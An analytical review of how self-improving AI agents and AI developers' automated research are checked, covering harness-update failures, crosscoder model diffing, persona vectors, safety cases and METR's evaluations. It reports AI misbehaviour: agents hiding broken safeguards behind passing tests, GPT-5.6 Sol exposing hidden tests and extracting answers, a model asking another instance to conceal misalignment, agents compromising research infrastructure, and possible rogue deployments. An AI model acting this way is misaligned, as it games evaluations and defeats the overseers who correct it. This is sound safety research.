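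In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of updates that fail in practice. Without involving an attacker, they used existing methods to evolve an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools while keeping its language model, Qwen3-32B, fixed. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the same task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They considered only cases where the agent was safe in the first three runs and could do the task with either update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and they could trace the violation to the combination in the run's log.

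They also tested triples, which qualified only if the agent stayed safe with every single update and every pair.

| Benchmark | Qualifying pair tests | Unsafe together | Qualifying triple tests | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

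In an example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, one update adds Bob to a group that may use certain bank accounts, and another adds a new account to that group's list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but the two together do. The login rules that So and colleagues studied fit the same pattern, because the agent could safely lose either of two rules but not both.

The experiment is good evidence that such failures happen without an attacker, and the 18 triples show that testing every pair would still miss some. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't indicate how common the failures are in deployed systems. All the AgentDojo pairs involved the same evolved tool, and all the tasks were variants of one request to calculate a refund, so the 22 failures may all come from one fault.

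Chance is a bigger worry for Agent Security Bench, where the evolved tools included one for shutting down a system. If an agent misused such a tool in 1.5% of runs regardless of its other updates, about 1.5% of the qualifying pairs would look like combination failures. The logs make this explanation less likely, but repeated runs of each configuration would test it more directly.

Combinations within one component can fail too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues in which experiences that were harmless on their own weakened an agent's safety when combined, and work by Shang and colleagues in which harmless skills together lowered an agent's performance.

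Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a monitor to catch failures across components, using a map of which components are likely to interact. When all the components in a mapped combination become active before the same action, the monitor checks that action and can block it. It reduced the 43 pair failures to three while checking 20% to 34% of actions. However, it judged actions by the same safety criteria that the benchmarks used to count failures. The owners of a real agent wouldn't have such exact criteria, so their monitor would probably miss more failures.

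### Harmless memories in a new setting

A single stored experience can also become unsafe when the agent applies it to a different situation. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents that remembered a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. Agents that remembered a request for kindness endorsed incorrect work, and those that remembered a legitimate repair to a test hid broken safeguards behind passing tests.

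Even the stronger Claude models cheated more on a coding benchmark when they had memory. The experiments covered mostly one family of models, in scenarios designed to bring out harm, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Like the coding agent's advice to skip slow tests, the stored note leaves out the limits of the original permission. A checker therefore has to consider the note together with the tasks that might retrieve it.

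*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) proposes a way to measure this as memory grows. Researchers save snapshots of an agent's memory, run the same test with each, and record separately whether the agent retrieved something that could mislead it and whether it then did harm. Suppose such retrievals rise from 5% to 20% of tests, and the agent does harm after one in ten of them throughout. The agent handles each bad memory as well as before, but the rate of harm rises from 0.5% to 2% solely because its memory has grown.

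An agent's safety also depends on the mix of memories it accumulates. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interleaved ordinary experience with experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of completing harmful tasks steadily made the agent less safe. Records of refusals made it safer but less useful, so a system can't simply fill its memory with refusals.

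### Comparing the insides of two versions

People can read a system's notes, prompts and tools. But when a system retrains its weights, almost every weight may change slightly, and a list of the changes is useless to a person. Model diffing instead compares what two networks represent internally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens it to the tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program, so they don't have to reread all of it.

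The usual instrument is a crosscoder, a small extra network that learns one dictionary of features for both versions. A feature is a recurring pattern that ideally corresponds to a single concept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers run both versions on the same texts and record the activations in a middle layer of each.
2. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into a list of feature strengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed 131,072 features, of which about 200 could be active at a time.
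3. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ in the old version and bᵢ in the new one. The crosscoder tries to rebuild both sets of activations from the same strengths fᵢ:

   old activations ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ

   new activations ≈ Σ fᵢbᵢ

4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make both reconstructions as accurate as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, each has to capture something that recurs.
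5. The engineers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

   share in new version = |bᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

A share near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally. A share near 1 suggests the feature is new, and a share near 0 suggests the system has lost it. If the lengths are 1 in the old version and 3 in the new, the share is 0.75.

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied a crosscoder to models from different companies. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B, without anyone specifying these features in advance. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the features, the models' answers changed accordingly. For example, they could increase or decrease Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics. This is much stronger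 evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the feature affects behaviour.

Comparisons between versions of one model are more relevant to growth. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to recognising evaluations emerged during training. This resembles the check Thórisson wanted, because it compares patterns across a large part of a network at different times. But engineers choose the layers, interpret the features and decide whether a change is acceptable, so the system doesn't verify its own growth.

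### Differences that the method creates

Some of the "new" features that a crosscoder finds are not new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined comparisons between a base model and the same model after training for chat. They identified two ways in which a concept that both versions have can look exclusive to the chat model:

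- **Complete shrinkage:** the crosscoder shrinks the feature's direction in the base model to zero, although the base model does represent the concept. The concept ends up in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.
- **Latent decoupling:** the crosscoder uses other features to represent the same concept in the base model, so the concept appears under different entries for the two versions.

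To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and, for each version of the model, find the multiple of it that best explains the activations. They then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both versions. If the multiples were 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio would be 0.9 and the feature would have been wrongly labeled new.

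The size of the dictionary can also create differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which researchers knew which concepts the two networks shared. With 1,024 features for 700 concepts, shared and exclusive features differed in how often they were active. With 4,096 features for 450 concepts, the difference disappeared. Barez and colleagues list another known problem, that retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point can produce different features. Owners who train one dictionary in January and another in June may therefore see changes that have nothing to do with the agent.

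A crosscoder can also miss real differences. A shared feature helps rebuild both sets of activations, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced this bias by reserving some features for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, their version generally found more of the exclusive concepts but raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, though reserving even 5% of 131,072 features produces about 6,500 candidates to check.

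Self-improving systems are also difficult to check because each accepted change may be small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) attempts to detect the subtle shifts that come from training on a narrow task, arguing that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to do so. Comparing versions that are further apart might help, as it does with test scores.

### Directions that track character

Owners who already know which trait worries them can use a simpler method. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that goes with a trait such as flattery or altruism. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to calculate one. Researchers collect pairs of answers in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't, according to ratings by a language model. They average the activations over each answer and then calculate:

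v = average of (activations with the trait − activations without it)

To track the trait, engineers can measure how far a version's average activations h on ordinary questions extend along this direction:

trait score = (h · v) / |v|

A rising score for flattery would be a warning even if none of the questions gave the model an obvious chance to flatter.

Traits need not correspond to single features. Jiralerspong and Bricken calculated directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama and compared each with all the features in their dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and the best matches were only 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38. Yet they transferred the sycophantic direction to Qwen by combining several shared features, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. Someone who checked the dictionary one feature at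 a time could miss a change in such a trait, so Thórisson seems right in this case that some changes show up only in patterns across many parts.

A direction can go out of date as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared persona vectors from checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If a trait shifts activations by 10 units along its current direction, a vector with a similarity of 0.3 would measure a shift of only 3. Engineers still using the old vector could mistake this for a weakening of the trait. To avoid this, they can recalculate the vector for each version and check that it still affects behaviour.

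### Descriptions that go out of date

The same problem affects descriptions of the whole system. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system's data, weights and scaffold jointly determine its behaviour, so changing one alters what the other two describe. Suppose the coding agent's notes warn that its search tool returns too many lines. When the agent replaces the tool, the unchanged note becomes false. The paper's system, MetaRSI-v1, therefore goes back to its record of failures after each step that alters its abilities.

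This suggests a limit on the speed of safe growth. If owners need an accurate description of a system to judge its next change, and every change makes the description out of date, then the system can't safely change faster than they can describe it again. Suppose a full description takes a week and the system makes ten changes a day. The description will be 70 changes out of date when it is finished. The owners could examine all 70 changes as a batch, but it would be harder to tell which one caused a problem.

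Some descriptions of a system stay correct when part of it changes. For example, adding a search tool doesn't affect a correct statement that the operating system blocks access to other projects. The argument is therefore too strong if it means that every change invalidates every description. Zhang, Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that partial updates can work. Their monitor revises its map only around the part that changed. On AgentDojo, it needed 82 additional test runs per update, compared with 1,200 for SHE, which retests the whole scaffold. The monitor let through two of the 22 unsafe combinations, while SHE let through six.

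How far the monitor should look around a change is a matter of judgement. When it considered connections up to two steps away instead of three, it missed four unsafe combinations. Extending the search from three steps to four caught no additional unsafe combinations and raised the share of actions the monitor had to check from 34% to 48%.

Retraining the weights is harder to handle this way because its effects aren't confined to one neighbourhood. But the persona vectors moved most early in training and less later, so a description of a mature network may stay accurate for longer. Better tools could also shorten the week that a new description takes. The limit on speed therefore depends on the speed of checking, and both could change as AI systems take over more of the work. Gong and colleagues leave open whether a protection that works at one checkpoint still works after a long series of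 different updates, so nobody can yet say how often a new description is needed.

### When testing behaviour is enough

Many engineers would skip the internal checks and test the finished agent, because its owners care about what it does. An end-to-end test runs the complete agent on realistic tasks, so it includes whatever interactions those tasks trigger. It also avoids the false differences that crosscoders create.

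This position has experimental support. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue for model diffing partly because traditional behavioural tests require people to know what to look for. But in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe in ordinary language how two models' behaviour differed. This approach performed about as well as a method based on internal features, and the differences it found were usually more abstract. People can therefore look for unexpected changes without examining the network's internals.

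A system can still behave differently after testing than it did during it. SHE missed six of the 22 unsafe combinations even though it tested the whole scaffold, and a test can only reveal interactions that its tasks trigger. A change of model can also expose the loss of a safeguard, as So and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues raise the further possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing but has other aims.

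How much these gaps matter depends on what the specification requires.

| Clause | Is an end-to-end test enough? | What an internal check can add |
|---|---|---|
| Target, such as 150 repairs by December | Yes, if the tasks represent the real work | Little, except to explain a failure |
| Floor on a skill | Yes, for the skills and conditions tested | Signs of a loss that the tasks don't bring out |
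| Ceiling on running time or memory | Yes, for typical work | Limits that the computer enforces in every case |
| Ceiling on a dangerous skill | No, because a failed attempt doesn't prove inability | Signs of an ability that the system didn't use in the test |
| Invariant on a protected file | No, because a changed file may not affect the test | An exact comparison with the original |
| Ban on an action in every situation | No, because the tests are only a sample | Access controls, and signs of a hidden trigger |
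| Rate limit on measured performance | Yes, if the tests are frequent enough | Little |

The objection is therefore strongest for clauses about ordinary performance. For dangerous skills and behaviour in rare situations, internal evidence is useful but not conclusive. A crosscoder can miss a feature just as a test can miss a skill, and Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

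The two kinds of check can inform each other. If a crosscoder finds what looks like a new feature for refusing copyrighted text, engineers can write tests about copyright and see whether the agent's behaviour has changed. If the tests show no change, the feature may be an artefact, or the tests may not have triggered it. The engineers can then strengthen the feature artificially to find out what it does.

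## How AI developers measure growth in their own models

An AI company whose models help to build their successors is a large evaluation loop. The company keeps producing better versions of a system that does much of its work, although no model there rewrites itself alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own loop. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

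| Part of the loop | Who or what fills it at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Researchers, and the agents that write code and run experiments for them |
| Evaluator | Benchmarks, models that act as judges, staff, and sometimes outsiders |
| Specification | The company's own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Gate | The people who decide whether to continue a training run or release a model |

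At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. One monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and it blocked at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. These counts don't measure how many harmful actions both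 monitors missed.

Stopping a whole line of research is harder. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it put further restrictions on Astra, a model that might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A specification meant to slow growth would therefore have to cover all of a company's research, because researchers can switch to another model when one is restricted.

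### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it.

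The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No work had reached AL5, and over 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels of AI contribution.

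Claude models therefore both gather and grade the evidence about Claude, which exposes the index to the biases of self-grading. If the same judge rated both months, consistent leniency would have raised both figures, but the February figure was close to zero. Engineers could test the judge by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves. The choice of July's tasks could also matter, because the list may leave out work that people did in February and have since stopped doing.

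A steep rise in the index can come from a modest change in the work. For example, agents might need two corrections on a typical task in February and one in August. If the judge says an agent "leads" with one correction but not with two, all these tasks would move up a level together. Such a jump is easier to interpret when developers publish the share at every level, not only at AL4.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, then:

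overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude probably speeds up work at AL3 too, but the index doesn't show by how much.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

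The definition includes no success rate and no limit on human help, so a system that succeeded one time in ten, with constant help, might meet it. In the previous six months, over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't contradict the announcement, because human interns need help too.

OpenAI measures how much computing its researchers use to run agents and how many experiments they run. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing supply also grew, and that these measures are hard to translate into research progress.

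Success rates, a more relevant measure, generally rose between January and July. However, an AI classifier labeled the outcomes, and the published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. With 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the reported rate would be 75%, but the true rate would be 60% if all the uncertain tasks had failed.

High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people choose what to work on. However, a good plan can be short, so output length is a poor measure of who made the decisions.

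### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

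METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

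METR also made its own estimate during eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

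METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

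Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

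Anthropic's threshold covers only the speed-up caused by AI, so AI's effect has to be separated from other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI then contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, and the speed-up from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. For AI alone to double the pace, the total speed-up would have to be 2.25. That is well within METR's interval, so whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold can't be determined from this measurement.

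Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Both figures could be right, because by the formula above, a twelvefold gain on about half of the work would make the work as a whole 1.9 times as fast. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a similar but smaller gap. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the change in the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

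In the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model doesn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended prospectus that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. He points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

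Acting on a forecast makes sense because a change in the growth rate becomes visible only after several new models, and better security takes time to build. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate during METR's eleven-week review. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The company could make checking easier by publishing, in advance, the measurement that would show the forecast to be wrong.

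### A ceiling written in hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to score better, without solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

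| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

A small example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 50% (three out of six) and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's case was worse because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative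 long tasks.

A company might promise stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. By METR's estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below or far above that threshold, depending on a scoring rule that isn't part of the promise. A company that sets a threshold in hours therefore has to specify the tasks, the scaffold and the treatment of cheating.

The standard rule gives a model no credit for cheating. This is cautious when checking whether a model has reached a target, but dangerous when checking whether it is below a ceiling. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can underestimate its ability, and a model could stay under the ceiling by cheating more. To show that a model is below a ceiling, its developer should count doubtful attempts as successes. This may overstate the model's ability, since a trick that works in a test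 environment may be useless on a real project, but testers can check a false alarm by removing the loophole and running the task again.

Some ceilings are too high to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Checking a ceiling of 100 hours would require tasks that take people weeks, and few such tasks have results that a program can grade.

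METR considers none of its three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment seems reasonable, but METR reached it from general evidence about the model after the specific test had failed to give a usable number.

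The cheating is also evidence about safety. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had found bad behaviour through monitoring and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### What a safety case must argue

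Since the July incident, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Developers can organise such evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development too, including training and fine-tuning.

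A safety case for continuing a reinforcement-learning run would need:

- a claim with clear limits, such as "two more weeks of training in this environment pose no unacceptable risk";
- a list of the ways in which the run could cause harm;
- an argument that each kind of harm is unlikely, or that staff would stop it in time;
- evidence for every step of the argument;
- the assumptions behind it, and the findings that would overturn them.

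The argument matters as much as the test results. Suppose the coding agent's sandbox and a monitor each stop 95% of escape attempts. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of attempts succeed (0.05 × 0.05), but if the same trick defeats both, up to 5% do. The case therefore has to show that the safeguards don't share a weakness. It also can't just assume the sandbox is secure. OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, so any case that assumed the infrastructure was secure would have been wrong.

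Evidence also goes out of date faster during training than after release, because training changes the model. A test on the first day may reveal little about the same model two weeks later. The case could expire on a set date, or be suspended if a hacking score rises by a set amount. Before continuing the run, the developers would then have to compare the current model with the one they first tested, much as Thórisson wanted a growing system to do.

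A written argument helps only if someone looks for its faults. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 made broadly this kind of argument about automated research, and in May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's later estimate supports this objection, since research seems to have accelerated a great deal while none of the work in Anthropic's index was fully autonomous.

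### Who checks the developers

Outsiders get most of this evidence from the companies. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI performs, the computing power it directs, or how much model improvement comes from its ideas. Anthropic's index partly fills the first of these gaps, but only for Anthropic, which plans to keep publishing the figures.

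Sarma and colleagues add that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later systems.

AI companies disagree about how much outside checking they need. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers.

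The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as running existing models and building new applications. The proposal addresses the shift that OpenAI observed in August, when restrictions on Astra moved computing power to other models in training.

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI developers' internal models during 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its conclusions was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Public benchmarks could not have supported this conclusion because the public had never seen the models.

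An outside evaluator can have access to a developer's models without being independent of the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. At Anthropic, METR took no payment apart from free use of the models, and could disclose that there were redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

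Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. A second group of evaluators could examine the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would test the conclusion without revealing the methods.

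METR, an outside organization, used much of the same data as Anthropic, and its estimate of 1.9 was close to the one in Anthropic's private report. Anthropic's public report had left out how close the company's figure was to the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic announced its new determination.

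A shared measure would make companies easier to compare. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. The measure has no maximum score for models to reach and needs no judge. But companies would have to use the same unseen text and count words in the same way. Perplexity also applies to the first stage of training, so it would miss skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning.

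Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's review, which began earlier. Permanent evaluators could follow a model through training and notice when a test or an index changes, which is difficult in a review lasting a few weeks. Whether the public can rely on them will depend largely on what they are allowed to publish when they disagree with the company.
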